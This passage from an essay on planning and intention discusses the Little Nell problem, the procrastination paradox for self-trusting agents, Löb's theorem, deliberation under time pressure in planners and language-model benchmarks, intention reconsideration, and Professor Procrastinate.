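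Some critics reject this approach entirely because they think planning and prediction are different kinds of mental work. They say a forecast should follow the evidence, while a plan should depend on what the agent values. They accept that human brains use some of the same machinery for both, but regard this as an accident of evolution that designers have no reason to copy. That seems a fair reply to arguments based only on the brain. But it does not show that combining the two must give bad results, and Levine's repaired method chooses the right ticket.

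Defenders can answer that an agent making a complicated plan has to predict its own decisions. The courier cannot sensibly decide whether to pack an overnight bag without predicting whether she will accept a morning job in the town. But when the job comes up, her decision may depend on whether she packed the bag. She therefore has to predict her answer when she packs and choose it when the job comes up, and predicting that she will accept can make her more likely to do so. An agent has to pass information back and forth between planning and prediction, but its wish for an outcome need not raise its estimate of that outcome's probability.

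There is also a practical objection to mixing preferences with forecasts. People who let their goals guide which futures they imagine may stop considering the bad ones, or start rating them as improbable so that they can ignore them. They are then unprepared for problems they could have foreseen. On this view, people should forecast as neutrally as they can, consider futures they dislike, and apply their preferences only when choosing what to do now. The evidence for this is mostly informal observation, so it is hard to know how common the problem is.

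The ticket example shows how a machine could make the same mistake. Planning as inference gives ticket A a 99.96 per cent chance of winning, but only under the supposition of success. A program that used this figure for other decisions would take on commitments it probably couldn't meet. If it held ticket A and someone offered to lend it 5 against its winnings, it would need to base its decision on the 10 per cent chance that the winnings would cover the loan.

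## When expecting success removes the reason to act

An agent that expects to reach its goal can wrongly conclude that it has nothing left to do. Suppose the courier intends to deliver the parcel by six and therefore believes that it will arrive by then. She reasons that if it will arrive anyway, she doesn't need to drive. So she stays at home, and the parcel never leaves the depot.

McDermott (1982), in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans*, illustrated this mistake with a scene from melodrama. A villain has tied Little Nell to a railway track, and a train is coming. A planning program called Dudley has the rule that if Nell is going to be mashed, it must remove her from the tracks. It then goes through these steps:

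1. It infers that Nell is going to be mashed, so it has to move her.
2. It finds a way to reach her in time, and adds to its model of the world that it will carry out this plan.
3. Nell is now not going to be mashed, so the part of the program that keeps its beliefs consistent deletes the belief that she is.
4. That belief was the only justification for the plan, so the program deletes the plan too.
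5. Without the plan, Nell is going to be mashed after all, and the program is back where it started.

Depending on its details, the program might loop forever, or it might stop at the wrong moment and conclude that Nell is safe without any help. McDermott thinks that better programming alone would not fix this, because the logic does not specify the right answer. The program needs to represent that Nell will be mashed unless Dudley saves her, and its logic has no good way to express "unless".

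Thomason (2016), in *The Little Nell Problem*, brings the story to philosophers and makes Dudley a person. He forms the intention to rescue Nell, comes to believe that he will rescue her, drops the intention as pointless, and the train kills her. Three assumptions together produce this result:

1. If an agent intends to reach a goal, it believes that the goal will come about.
2. An agent should drop an intention if the goal will come about anyway.
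3. To find out whether the goal will come about anyway, the agent only has to check whether it believes that the goal will come about.

Some philosophers think people can intend to do something without believing they will succeed. On this view, a Dudley who has doubts can keep his intention, but a confident Dudley would still drop his. Yet most people who set out to post a letter are confident they will post it, and they keep walking to the postbox. So even if intention doesn't require belief in success, we need to explain why confident people keep their intentions.

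### Rules for dropping an intention

Some intentions do become pointless. In Thomason's example, Alex expects to have no beer for the weekend, so he intends to buy some. If he then finds beer in his refrigerator, or a friend tells him that she will bring some, he can reasonably drop the intention. A good rule has to allow this while still requiring Dudley to go to the tracks.

Andrew Haas proposed in 1985 that Dudley acts because Nell *might* be mashed. As Thomason explains it, Dudley believes that the train hits her in at least one possible future. He still believes this after he decides to save her and expects to succeed, so he still has a reason to act. Haas therefore keeps the link between intention and belief, but denies that expecting to achieve a goal is enough to make the intention pointless.

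But on this account Alex should still go to the shop, because his friend might forget the beer. Thomason adds that mere possibilities would give people far too many reasons to act. A share price might rise, which would be a reason to buy, and might fall, which would be a reason to sell. If the villain were about to toss a coin to choose between tying Nell to the tracks and throwing her in the river, Dudley would have to adopt contradictory goals.

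*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) makes intentions harder to drop by defining them as a kind of *persistent goal*. As *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) restates the definition, an agent has a persistent goal if it has chosen that something will be true later, believes that it is not true yet, and will not give up this choice until it believes either that the goal is true or that it never will be. Nell isn't safe yet, and Dudley doesn't think the rescue is impossible, so he has to keep his intention even though he believes she *will* be safe. In a 2005 thesis with the same title as the 2007 paper, Creel ran the story as a program with persistent goals, and the program saved Nell.

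This solution gives up the assumption that an agent should drop an intention if the goal will come about anyway. It works for Alex when he finds beer in the refrigerator, because he has what he wanted. It works less well when his friend promises to bring some, because Alex doesn't have the beer yet and could still get it, so he must go on intending to buy it. Thomason thinks this persistence may suit a robot that takes its goals from commands, but is too rigid for an agent that forms its own.

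Cohen and Levesque's theory does sometimes let an agent leave a goal to someone else. Creel reports their theorem that an agent cannot intend to achieve something if the agent believes that someone else will achieve it and that it can happen only once. That would release Dudley if he learned that the sheriff was about to untie Nell, but it might not release Alex, because a house can be restocked with beer more than once.

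The theory also allows an agent to make its commitment relative to a further condition. Rao and Georgeff contrast this *relativized* commitment with the *fanatical* kind, which ends only in success or impossibility. Whether a relativized commitment survives the expectation of success depends on the condition. If Dudley's commitment is relative to the belief that Nell is going to be mashed, he loses it as soon as he expects to save her. If it is relative to the belief that she will be mashed unless he saves her, he keeps it, but only because the condition concerns what will happen if he doesn't save her.

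Thomason therefore returns to the word "unless". He accepts that agents believe their intentions will succeed and that they should drop pointless ones, but he replaces the crude test for pointlessness. Two possible wordings of the new test fail. One tells Dudley to drop the intention if Nell would survive even if he did nothing, but his real alternative might be to cook breakfast, which is different from doing nothing. Another tells him to drop it if she would survive even if he didn't act on this particular plan. But if there were two equally good routes to the tracks, and he would take the second if he didn't take the first, Nell would survive without his present plan, and that is no reason to abandon it.

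In the version that Thomason accepts, an agent should drop an intention if the goal would come about without the agent acting on *any* plan to reach it. Alex can stay at home because he would have beer even if he made no effort to get any, but Dudley has to go because Nell would die if he made no effort to save her.

Decision theory gives the same results by comparing actions. Suppose Dudley has a 0.9 chance of saving Nell if he goes and no chance if he cooks breakfast. While he intends to go, his credence that she will live is 0.9, but his decision depends on the difference between 0.9 and 0. If Alex's friend remembers the beer 95 times out of 100, a trip to the shop raises his chance of having some by only 0.05, which is probably not worth the walk. Alex can therefore consider the risk that she will forget without treating it as a decisive reason to go. Thomason mentions probabilities but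 sets them aside because they don't bear directly on the Little Nell problem, and notes that degrees of belief are hard to reconcile with ordinary reasoning about means and ends.

Thomason's own rule can fail to settle what to do when two people rely on each other. Dudley and his colleague Dick Daring promise each other to rescue Nell if the other doesn't, and they cannot communicate afterward. If each considers only the other's promise, each concludes that Nell will survive without him, and both stay at home. If each also works out that the other will reason this way, both go. Each further layer of reasoning reverses both decisions.

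Thomason doesn't count this against the rule, on the grounds that common sense gives no answer here either. That seems too generous. Most people would say that both men should go, since that would waste only one man's morning, while Nell dies if neither goes. The rule can't give that advice because it depends only on whether the goal would be achieved, not on how bad a mistake would be.

### Checking what the success depends on

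McDermott doubted that a program could use a rule containing "unless", but Thomason describes two practical ways to approximate one. One is for Dudley to check what would happen if he carried on with his day. Before he heard about Nell, he meant to make breakfast, eat it, wash the dishes and read a novel, so he only has to work out whether the train would hit her while he did those things.

Storing the reasons for each belief takes less computation. The program can then check whether its reasons for expecting the goal to come about include any of its own intended actions. Dudley still needs his intention to untie Nell, because it is why he expects her to live. Alex expects to have beer because his friend is bringing some, so he doesn't need his own intention to get it. Planners that use causal links already keep similar records.

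This works well only if the program stores all its reasons for a belief. If Alex still intends to go to the shop when his friend calls, he has two reasons to expect beer, and the program must check whether he could still expect it without the trip. A program that recorded only the trip would send him to the shop unnecessarily, which is a much less serious mistake than leaving Nell on the tracks.

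The approximate test can also give a different result from Thomason's rule. Suppose the sheriff will rescue Nell, but only if Dudley doesn't. Nell would survive without Dudley, so under Thomason's rule, Dudley should drop his intention to rescue her. But he expects her to live because he is going himself, so under the approximate test, he should keep it.

This difference helps the two rescuers if both have already decided to go, because each then expects Nell to live as a result of his own actions, and both keep their intentions. But Dudley might instead reason that Nell is safe either way, since he will save her if he goes and Dick will save her if he doesn't. His belief that she will live would then no longer depend on his going, and under the test, he could stay at home.

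McDermott's paper already contained part of this answer. Its logic represents many possible futures, and counts an action as preventing an event if the event happens in some of those futures but in none where the agent takes the action. McDermott also suggests that a program could link a task to something bad that would happen in another possible future. Dudley's plan would then still be justified, because Nell dies in the futures where he does nothing.

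James Allen objected that in this strict sense nobody can prevent anything, since some unlikely event could always undo their efforts. McDermott conceded that the analysis leaves out probabilities, but added that so does planning in general.

### The button that nobody presses

Dudley's argument that Nell is safe either way becomes more dangerous when there are many agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky described such a case in 2013, in connection with research on programs that modify themselves or build their successors. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announces related work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. A *tiling agent* approves building other agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats.

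In the *procrastination paradox*, someone has to press a button, but it doesn't matter on which day. A different agent is in charge each day, and there is no last day. An agent may take an action, including doing nothing, only if it can prove that someone will then press the button.

Monday's agent considers leaving the button alone. It knows that Tuesday's agent follows the same rule, and so will do only what it has proved will lead to someone pressing the button. It also trusts Tuesday's agent to prove only true things. It concludes that Tuesday's agent or a later one will press the button anyway, so it leaves it alone. Tuesday's agent then reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on. No agent ever presses the button, even though each has proved that someone will.

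*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a version with probabilities. The agents get the probabilities from a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. *B*(*n*) is the claim that someone presses the button on day *n* or later. The agent in charge on day *n* must press the button if the probability of *B*(*n* + 1) is below 1. Otherwise, it may take any action.

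Suppose that the probability of *B*(*n*) is below 1 for some day *n*. The probability of *B*(*n* + 1) must then be below 1 too, because anyone who presses on a later day also makes *B*(*n*) true. But then the agent on day *n* has to press the button, so the probability of *B*(*n*) is 1, which contradicts the assumption. *B*(*n*) therefore has probability 1 for every *n*. Every agent is certain that a later one will press the button, so none of them has to.

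One reader of the post points out that this argument has an inductive step but no starting point. If Friday were the last day, Friday's agent would have nobody to rely on and would have to press the button. Thursday's agent could then rely on Friday's, and so on back to Monday. Without a last day, each agent's confidence rests only on the confidence of the next. The agents can't learn from experience either, because even if nobody has pressed the button by day 1,000, someone still could later.

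### Why an agent cannot simply trust its own proofs

Monday's agent assumes that whatever Tuesday's agent proves is true. Both agents reason in the same way, but trusting everything that its own way of reasoning can prove creates a problem for Monday's agent, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, a standard formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if *A* has a proof, then *A* is true" only if it can already prove *A*.

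To see why, suppose an agent trusts its own proofs of some claim *A*. It can construct a sentence *S* that means "if *S* has a proof, then *A* is true". The agent can reason that if *S* has a proof, it can check that proof and so also prove that *S* has one. Together with *S*, this proves *A*, and *A* is then true because the agent trusts its proofs of *A*. The agent has now shown that if *S* has a proof, then *A* is true. This is what *S* means, so the agent has proved *S*, and because *S* now has a proof, it can conclude *A*. Since *A* could be any claim, even "0 = 1", an agent that trusted all its own proofs could prove every statement.

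*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes the problem this creates for delegation. A machine that may take some action only after verifying a certain sentence builds an assistant, which reasons exactly as it does, to look for a proof. When the assistant reports that it has found one, the machine knows that the sentence has a proof but can't infer that the sentence is true. It has to check the proof line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. The machine has the same problem with its own reasoning. It may have a short argument that it could prove a sentence, but it can't accept the sentence without the proof itself, which may be far too long to write out.

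The wider problem is *Vingean reflection*, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares discussed in 2015. An agent needs to trust its future self to pursue its goals intelligently, without being able to predict exactly what that self will do. *Embedded Agency* (2019) reports that agents are inconsistent if they trust their future selves because they trust their own reasoning. If they trust their future selves without a reason, they tend to be consistent but can believe false things and put off a task forever. It also notes that results so far cover only limited kinds of agents, such as those that aim for a good-enough result.

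### Repairs and what they cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of consistent theories in which each one proves that everything the next one proves is true. No theory has to prove that its own theorems are true. But Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, points out that the theories are unsound, meaning they prove some false statements. The agents in the paradox show how a consistent theory can be wrong. For any given day, they can confirm that nobody pressed the button, but this never contradicts their claim that someone will press it later.

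Fallenstein and Paul Christiano constructed a sequence of sound theories, each of which proves only that the next is consistent. If a consistent successor proves that something easy to check will *never* happen, the claim is true, because a single counterexample would expose a contradiction. But a consistent successor can prove that someone will press the button *some* day even if no one ever does. The agents therefore would not be able to trust a successor's proof that the button will be pressed, as they had wanted to.

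Weaver offers a weaker kind of trust. When the machine learns that a sentence has a proof, it may conclude that the sentence is *assertible*, meaning roughly that there is a perfect justification for it. Another rule lets the machine take any action based on "*A* is assertible" that it could take based on *A*, so it can act on its assistant's report without checking the proof. Weaver proves that if the machine's original axioms are true, these rules do not let it prove any false statement of arithmetic, or prove that one is assertible. However, the machine cannot in general infer that an assertible sentence is true, or assume that every sentence is either assertible or not assertible.

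This works for an assistant that only proves theorems. Delegating to a second agent that acts by itself is much harder, because the first agent has to approve in advance every judgement the second might make. Weaver's solution requires the first agent to prove a statement in which "it is assertible that" is repeated before "the goal is reached". Each successor needs one fewer repetition than the agent before it. An ordinary whole number can't go down by one forever, so Weaver uses symbols for numbers with no definite value. Weaver accepts that this is nonstandard and thinks the problem probably has no standard solution as it stands. A more cautious designer could let the second agent think but not act.

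The button problem also has simpler fixes. The designer could make the chain of agents finite, for instance by giving the first agent a counter that each successor must reduce by one. The last agent then has to press the button. But the designer has to decide in advance how many successors there can be, and the agents may put off pressing the button until the final day.

Another option is to make later presses worth less. Suppose pressing the button today is worth 1 and each day's delay reduces this by a tenth. Monday's agent can then get at most 0.9 by leaving the button to others, so it presses the button itself. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* suggests that an approach like this could probably lead to a proof that the agents act well. But the approach requires that events in the very distant future hardly matter. In the discussion of the post, the author asks whether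 a wonderful civilisation that lasted a very long time and then died could be almost as good as one that lasted forever. Someone who thinks it could not would have to reject this approach.

Another reader doubts that the paradox matters, since nobody can pass a task on infinitely many times in practice. The usual reply is that a person immediately sees that they have to press the button to get it pressed, so the formal theory fails to capture some sound human reasoning. This reply justifies studying the paradox but gives little reason to expect it in an agent with a deadline.

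### What the two problems share

Monday's agent and Dudley both fail to act because they expect their goals to come about, but they need different corrections. Dudley's expectation is true only while he keeps his intention, so he needs a better rule for dropping intentions. Monday's agent could follow Thomason's rule perfectly and still not press the button, because it believes that someone will press it even if the agent itself does nothing. It needs better grounds for that belief. Dudley and Dick are in a similar position to Monday's agent when each relies only on the other's promise, except that their reliance is circular rather than an endless chain.

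Löb's theorem can also create a problem for Thomason's rule. Dudley has to work out what would happen if he did not go, even though he is sure that he will. In the simplest kind of logic, "if *P*, then *Q*" is true whenever *P* is false. A program that could prove it was going to the tracks could therefore also prove "if I don't go, Nell will be fine", and under the rule it should then stay at home.

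*Embedded Agency* describes a similar mistake in a program that chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill. The program takes the ten unless it finds a proof that the five would leave it better off. A proof of the claim "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing" would make the program take the five. Both halves of the claim would then be true, the first because the program gets five and the second because it does not take the ten. Since a proof of the claim would make it true, Löb's theorem implies that the claim has a proof. If the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the five.

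Thomason avoids the simplest form of this mistake by using a logic of time and action, developed with Jeremy Lent, to work out what would follow from an action the agent might not take. Adding some uncertainty often doesn't prevent the mistake. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the choice between the two bills can still make the same mistake when reasoning about that case.

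An agent with a persistent goal can still procrastinate, because it can keep the goal without acting on it. Cohen and Levesque assumed that agents eventually drop every persistent goal. They proved that a goal will come true if the agent never comes to believe it impossible before dropping it, and never wrongly believes it achieved. Under these conditions, the agent can drop the goal only when it believes the goal has been achieved, as in Rao and Georgeff's proof about blindly committed agents.

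Munindar Singh objected in 1992 that this makes success far too easy. In an example that Creel quotes, Singh has the persistent goal that the German politician Helmut Kohl is on top of Mount Everest. Singh never believes this is impossible, and he is never wrong about whether Kohl is there. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even if neither of them tries and Kohl has never heard of the goal.

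Creel and colleagues respond with an assumption called *no infinite deferral*. If an agent has a persistent goal and does not come to believe it impossible, the agent must at some point form a plan and believe that it is now carrying out that plan. If it is right about what it is doing, the goal comes true. This rules out an agent that puts off pressing the button forever. But the assumption only specifies what the agent must do, not how a designer could make the agent do it. It also sets no deadline, so an agent that waited a million days to press the button would satisfy it. Dudley would also satisfy it if he planned to set out after the train had passed and had not yet realised that he would be too late.

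Creel and colleagues' version of Cohen and Levesque's theory of persistent goals uses a standard logic for belief called KD45, in which agents always know what they believe and never believe contradictions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that KD45 and several other standard logics become inconsistent if agents can also form self-referential sentences, like *S* in Löb's argument. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency and still give a defensible model of human-like knowledge and belief. To apply the theory to agents that reason about their own proofs, a designer would therefore need to replace its logic of belief as well as prevent procrastination.

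## When the agent's own deliberation threatens the plan

Dudley's thinking led to Little Nell's death because he expected to save her, but thinking can also make a plan fail in more ordinary ways. The courier might compare routes for so long that she leaves too late. She might turn back halfway because another job looks better, or decide to drive at four and never get round to it. *Deliberation risk* is the chance that a plan fails because the agent's own thinking delays, drops, changes or undermines it.

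Forecasts can easily leave out this risk. The courier's 0.9 is her chance of arriving on time if she sets off at four and keeps going. Suppose she has a 0.95 chance of setting off by then, and a 0.9 chance of not abandoning the trip once she has. Her chance of arriving on time is then 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.77. The expected loss on her hotel room rises from 8 to about 18. This is more than the surcharge of 15 for a refundable room, so she should pay it after all.

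### Running out of time to act

Most planning programs treat the world as if it stood still while they search for a plan. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car with a truck backing towards it. The car should get out of the way now and work out its route later. Likewise, a robot cooking dinner may have to put the water on to boil before it knows where all the ingredients will come from.

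A planner often doesn't know how long it has to think. The latest moment at which it can start depends on the actions in its plan, and it doesn't know those until it has found the plan. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) therefore treats the deadline as uncertain. The chance of finding a plan in time is

P(plan in time) = Σ P(search ends at *t*) × P(deadline is later than *t*),

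added up over every time *t* at which the search might end. Suppose the courier hears that the main road is shut and looks for another route. Her search is equally likely to take 5 minutes or 15. The route she finds is equally likely to be short, in which case she can leave up to 20 minutes from now, or long, in which case she must leave within 10. A 5-minute search is always quick enough, but a 15-minute search is quick enough only if the route is short. Her chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

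She may do better by driving while she thinks. If every route she is considering starts north, she can set off at once and lose nothing, but if they start in different directions, setting off rules some out. Coles and colleagues found that an earlier model of this choice was too optimistic about half-finished plans, which is dangerous when an action is irreversible. Their program also weighs what it could learn by searching a little longer against the drawbacks of delay. Under strong time pressure, it did better than a program that had to finish planning before it acted.

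Deciding whether to keep thinking also takes time. The problem is NP-hard even in a simplified version where the planner only divides its time between several half-finished plans, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The program therefore uses a rough rule.

Language models face the same difficulty, because they reason by producing text, which takes time. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested them on three games that advance at a fixed rate whether or not the model has finished thinking. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when it could produce 32,000 tokens, or fragments of text, between moves, but only 0.05 when it could produce 4,000. In Snake, the agent planned from where the snake had been when it began thinking, and steered the snake into a wall.

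An agent limited to short answers kept up with the games, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as they became harder. Wen and colleagues got better results by running a slow model alongside a fast one, which chose each move and could read the slow model's unfinished reasoning. Under the greatest time pressure, this combination scored 0.58.

Newer models still do much worse when time passes while they think. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 of them on 50 tasks, such as winning a live auction, and the best succeeded 44 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5, set to reason at length, completed 70 per cent of the tasks when the researchers paused the environment while it thought, but only 14 per cent in real time. In a board game that allowed ten seconds per move, another model noted the limit but kept rechecking the coordinates and took 12.52 seconds over its first decision.

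Thinking less can help one model and hurt another. When Tang and colleagues made each token take a fixed amount of simulated time, more reasoning cut Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44 to 30 per cent but raised Kimi-K3's from 24 to 36 per cent. Three fast models rarely failed by overthinking, but misjudging whether to act or wait caused a larger share of their failures than it did for the other models. The researchers suggest that a model should adjust its thinking to the time available. In Tetris, it could compare many positions while a piece is high above the stack, and fewer as the piece comes down.

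### Reopening a settled intention

Once the courier is on the road, she can endanger the plan by reconsidering it, or by failing to reconsider it when she should. Rao and Georgeff define three rules for when to give up an intention, which they call blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment, and she would act differently under each.

| What the courier learns on the way | Blindly committed | Single-minded | Open-minded |
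|---|---|---|---|
| Every route to the town is shut | Carries on | Gives up | Gives up |
| The client no longer wants the parcel, so she loses the goal | Carries on | Carries on | Gives up |

The open-minded courier's rule refers only to goals, but she still gives up when the routes are shut, because under strong realism she cannot keep a goal once she believes no path leads to it.

Blind commitment looks foolish in the table, but it is simple to program. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* describes a language called GOAL, whose agents keep each goal until they believe they have achieved it, unless the programmer explicitly instructs them to drop it. Rao and Georgeff also suggest a mixture, in which an agent is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. The courier could then drop the delivery if the client cancelled, without reconsidering her route at every junction.

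Agents built from language models may have no such rule. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) notes that handing a task to another agent, or entering it in a task field, does not create a commitment of this kind. The system would also have to record why the commitment is still active and which events justify continuing, delegating, suspending or abandoning it.

These rules cover when the agent should drop a plan, but not when it is worth stopping to think. Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack proposed a design in which an agent ignores any option that conflicts with its plans, unless a separate check lets the option through. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, explains that this check must take less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. The check must also make some mistakes, because if it always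 predicted the result of deliberation correctly, the agent would have no need to deliberate.

Researchers have tested such checks in Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent earns points by filling holes that appear at random. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff found that when the grid changed slowly, agents did best if they finished each task before reconsidering, because they wasted no time. When it changed very quickly, agents that reconsidered at every clock tick did best. Cariani finds fixed schedules too crude, because the need to reconsider depends on what has changed. But an agent that compared the overall value of every new option with that of its present plan would already be doing most of the deliberating.

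Cariani's solution is to compare options on single features that the agent already knows, such as pay or distance. If *dᵢ* measures how good an option is on feature *i*, the agent reconsiders when, for at least one feature,

*dᵢ*(new option) − *dᵢ*(current intention) > *τᵢ*,

where *τᵢ* is the threshold for that feature. Suppose the courier's delivery pays 100 and her threshold for pay is 30. She ignores an offer of 110 for a rival job. An offer of 150 makes her stop and think, though she may still carry on if the new job is too far away.

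This takes little effort and works for many kinds of task, but it can miss an option that is slightly better in several ways. A job that paid 120, was a little nearer and finished a little earlier might stay under every threshold, although the courier would clearly prefer it if she thought about it. She could lower her thresholds, but then she would stop to think more often.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, disputes the theory behind this design. Bratman holds that forming an intention ends deliberation about what to do, and that the agent then plans how to do it. The abstract argues that planning works differently in *reinforcement learning*, in which agents learn the value of actions from their results. Such an agent may also learn a model of its environment and plan by simulating what each action would lead to. Because the value of a first choice depends on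 the choices it opens up, the agent selects ends and means together. Researchers often find this pattern in experiments with two-stage choices.

The objection is persuasive about how agents reach a decision, since the courier can hardly decide whether to accept a delivery without thinking about the roads. But it does not show that she should keep simulating alternatives after she has chosen, and the time this takes is a good reason to stop. Bratman could accept that people consider means before they form an intention and still hold that the intention should normally end the comparison.

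### Professor Procrastinate

An agent can also settle on a plan early enough, learn nothing that counts against it, and still not carry it out. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced the standard example in 1986. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person to write the review and has the time, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, someone less qualified will write it.

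White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, sets out what makes such cases difficult. The best course of action has several steps, and it is up to the agent whether to complete them. Taking only the first step is worse than taking none, and the agent knows all this. Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, accepting and not writing it is worth −10, and declining is worth 0. If *p* is the probability that Procrastinate writes the review once he has accepted, accepting is worth

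10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

He should therefore accept only if *p* is above one half. If he has written three of the last ten reviews he agreed to write, and takes *p* to be 0.3, accepting is worth −4 and he should decline. The threshold depends on the stakes. If agreeing to a review and not writing it were worth −1 instead of −10, accepting would be worth 11*p* − 1, and he should accept if *p* were above 1/11.

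*Possibilists* reject this use of *p*. They hold that Procrastinate should do his part in the best course open to him, which is to accept the invitation and then write the review. Only his own choices would stop him from writing it, so on their view his habits don't excuse him from accepting. *Actualists* hold that he should do whatever would be best given what he would actually do afterwards, so he should decline. Jackson and Pargetter defend actualism, and accept the odd consequence that he ought to accept the invitation and write the review, but ought not to accept the invitation.

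Following possibilism leads him to the worst result, but actualism can seem to excuse him too easily. White imagines a friend who comes into money and says he will probably gamble it away, as if he could only guess at what he will do. But White also thinks that responsible people have to allow for their flaws. If you usually say something cruel when you phone your mother, it may be better not to call her on Mother's Day, even though you could call and be kind.

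White adds that people should not use their expected failings to get something they would otherwise have to give up. Suppose Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets, has learned an embarrassing one from a friend. He reasons that he will let it out eventually, so he may as well tell it now, when it would make him popular. This seems wrong even if his prediction is correct. But he might be justified in telling it now, when it would do little harm, if he expects to blurt it out later, when it would do far more.

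Procrastinate is like the second Pierre if he declines so that somebody else will write the review. A plain comparison of expected values cannot distinguish the two Pierres, because it counts Pierre's popularity as a benefit like any other. White's rule would exclude this benefit, since Pierre could not have it if he kept the secret as he should.

### Resolute and sophisticated choice

Decision theorists have a related dispute about how to plan a series of choices. A *sophisticated* chooser works backward from the last choice. If Procrastinate does this, he predicts that he will watch television the evening before the review is due instead of writing it. He therefore rules out the plan to accept and write, compares −10 for accepting with 0 for declining, and declines. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and later carries it out because he adopted it, even if television has become more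 tempting by then. If Procrastinate is resolute, he accepts, writes the review and gets 10. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in 1990.

Critics ask why anyone should follow a plan he would no longer choose. A resolute chooser can answer that people who reopen their plans whenever they are tempted get less of what they want. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar consideration as "cooperating with your past self". It treats this as separate from decision theory, which seems sensible, since a person may value sticking to his plans much as he values keeping promises.

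But being resolute is an ability, and Procrastinate can't gain it by assuming he has it. He presumably meant to write the seven reviews he never wrote. Unless something is different this time, another resolution gives him little reason to put *p* above 0.3. A person who usually keeps his resolutions can assume he will keep this one in the same way he assumes a road will be open, by considering how likely it is and how bad it would be to be wrong.

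Procrastinate can also make himself more likely to write the review. Suppose he gives a colleague 5, to keep if the review is late, and this raises *p* to 0.8. Accepting is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5, so he should accept. This side bet gives him more reason to write but leaves him free to watch television. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a stronger measure, called *binding*, which in effect turns your future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a decision.

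Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, also recommends finding a strategy of this kind, and thinks Procrastinate should decline if there isn't one. She thinks something is wrong even when the strategy works, because he has to plan around his own later decision as if someone else were going to make it. She thinks resisting the prediction suits Oedipus better than Procrastinate, because Oedipus's resolve not to kill his father never wavered and the Fates had to deceive him. Procrastinate's weak resolve is the reason for the prediction, so it would be irresponsible for him to rely on that resolve.

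### Predicting a choice while making it

Procrastinate is predicting a choice he will make later. Isaac Levi claimed that people cannot predict the choice they are making now, because "deliberation crowds out prediction". Wolfgang Spohn first gave the argument for this in 1977, and White explains it with the example of someone wondering whether to get out of bed. Suppose she thinks she will probably stay there. If she took this as a reason to get up, and decided to do so, she would no longer believe the prediction that gave her the reason. The prediction can't be a reason to stay in bed either, since she can make it false by getting up. The probability is therefore no use to her in deciding.

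White accepts this argument but points out that it applies only to the options in the present choice. So when Procrastinate decides whether to accept the invitation, he can still use a prediction about whether he will write the review.

Levi also made the stronger claim that people cannot assign these probabilities while they deliberate. One argument for it assumes that the bets a person would accept reveal her credence. Before the courier has chosen a route, somebody offers her a ticket for 99 that pays 100 if she takes the main road. If she has no strong preference between the routes, she can buy the ticket, take the main road and make a profit of 1. She would do this even if she had thought she was very unlikely to take that road, so the price she is willing to pay does not reveal her credence.

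Wlodek Rabinowicz examined such arguments in 2002 and concluded that an agent can predict a choice while still deliberating about it. James Joyce argued in the same year that these arguments depend on a faulty way of measuring belief, and Alan Hájek argued in 2016 that prediction has a place in deliberation. Joyce's point about measurement seems right. A belief can exist even if measuring it distorts it, just as water has a temperature even if the thermometer heats it and gives a false reading. Joyce agrees with Levi that agents' beliefs about their own decisions do not help to justify an action, but he thinks they help to cause it because they tend to be self-fulfilling.

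Hieronymi defends a bolder claim, that someone can be certain what she will decide and still have a decision to make. In one of her examples, neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain that lets them control her thoughts, and tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She believes them, but to walk intentionally she still has to decide to walk, and she will decide for reasons such as wanting some air, not because of evidence about what she will do. Whether to walk is a separate question from whether she will walk, and the prediction answers only the second.

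On this account, deciding makes sense when the outcome depends on the decision, however certain the outcome is. A person may have a genetic condition with a 30 per cent chance of becoming fatal whatever she does. The outcome is uncertain, but she has nothing to decide about it. Another person is completely certain that she will marry her partner, but that certainty would be an absurd reason not to decide to marry.

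An opponent could say that the second person is certain only because she has already decided. Hieronymi answers with the example of a woman whose best friend confidently predicts that the woman will adopt a child. The woman trusts her friend's judgement and so expects to adopt, but she has not yet worked through her own reasons. She doesn't need to forget the prediction to come to see why she should adopt. If anything, she becomes surer that her friend knows her well. The example is convincing evidence against Levi's stronger claim, at least for people.

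### The five-and-ten problem

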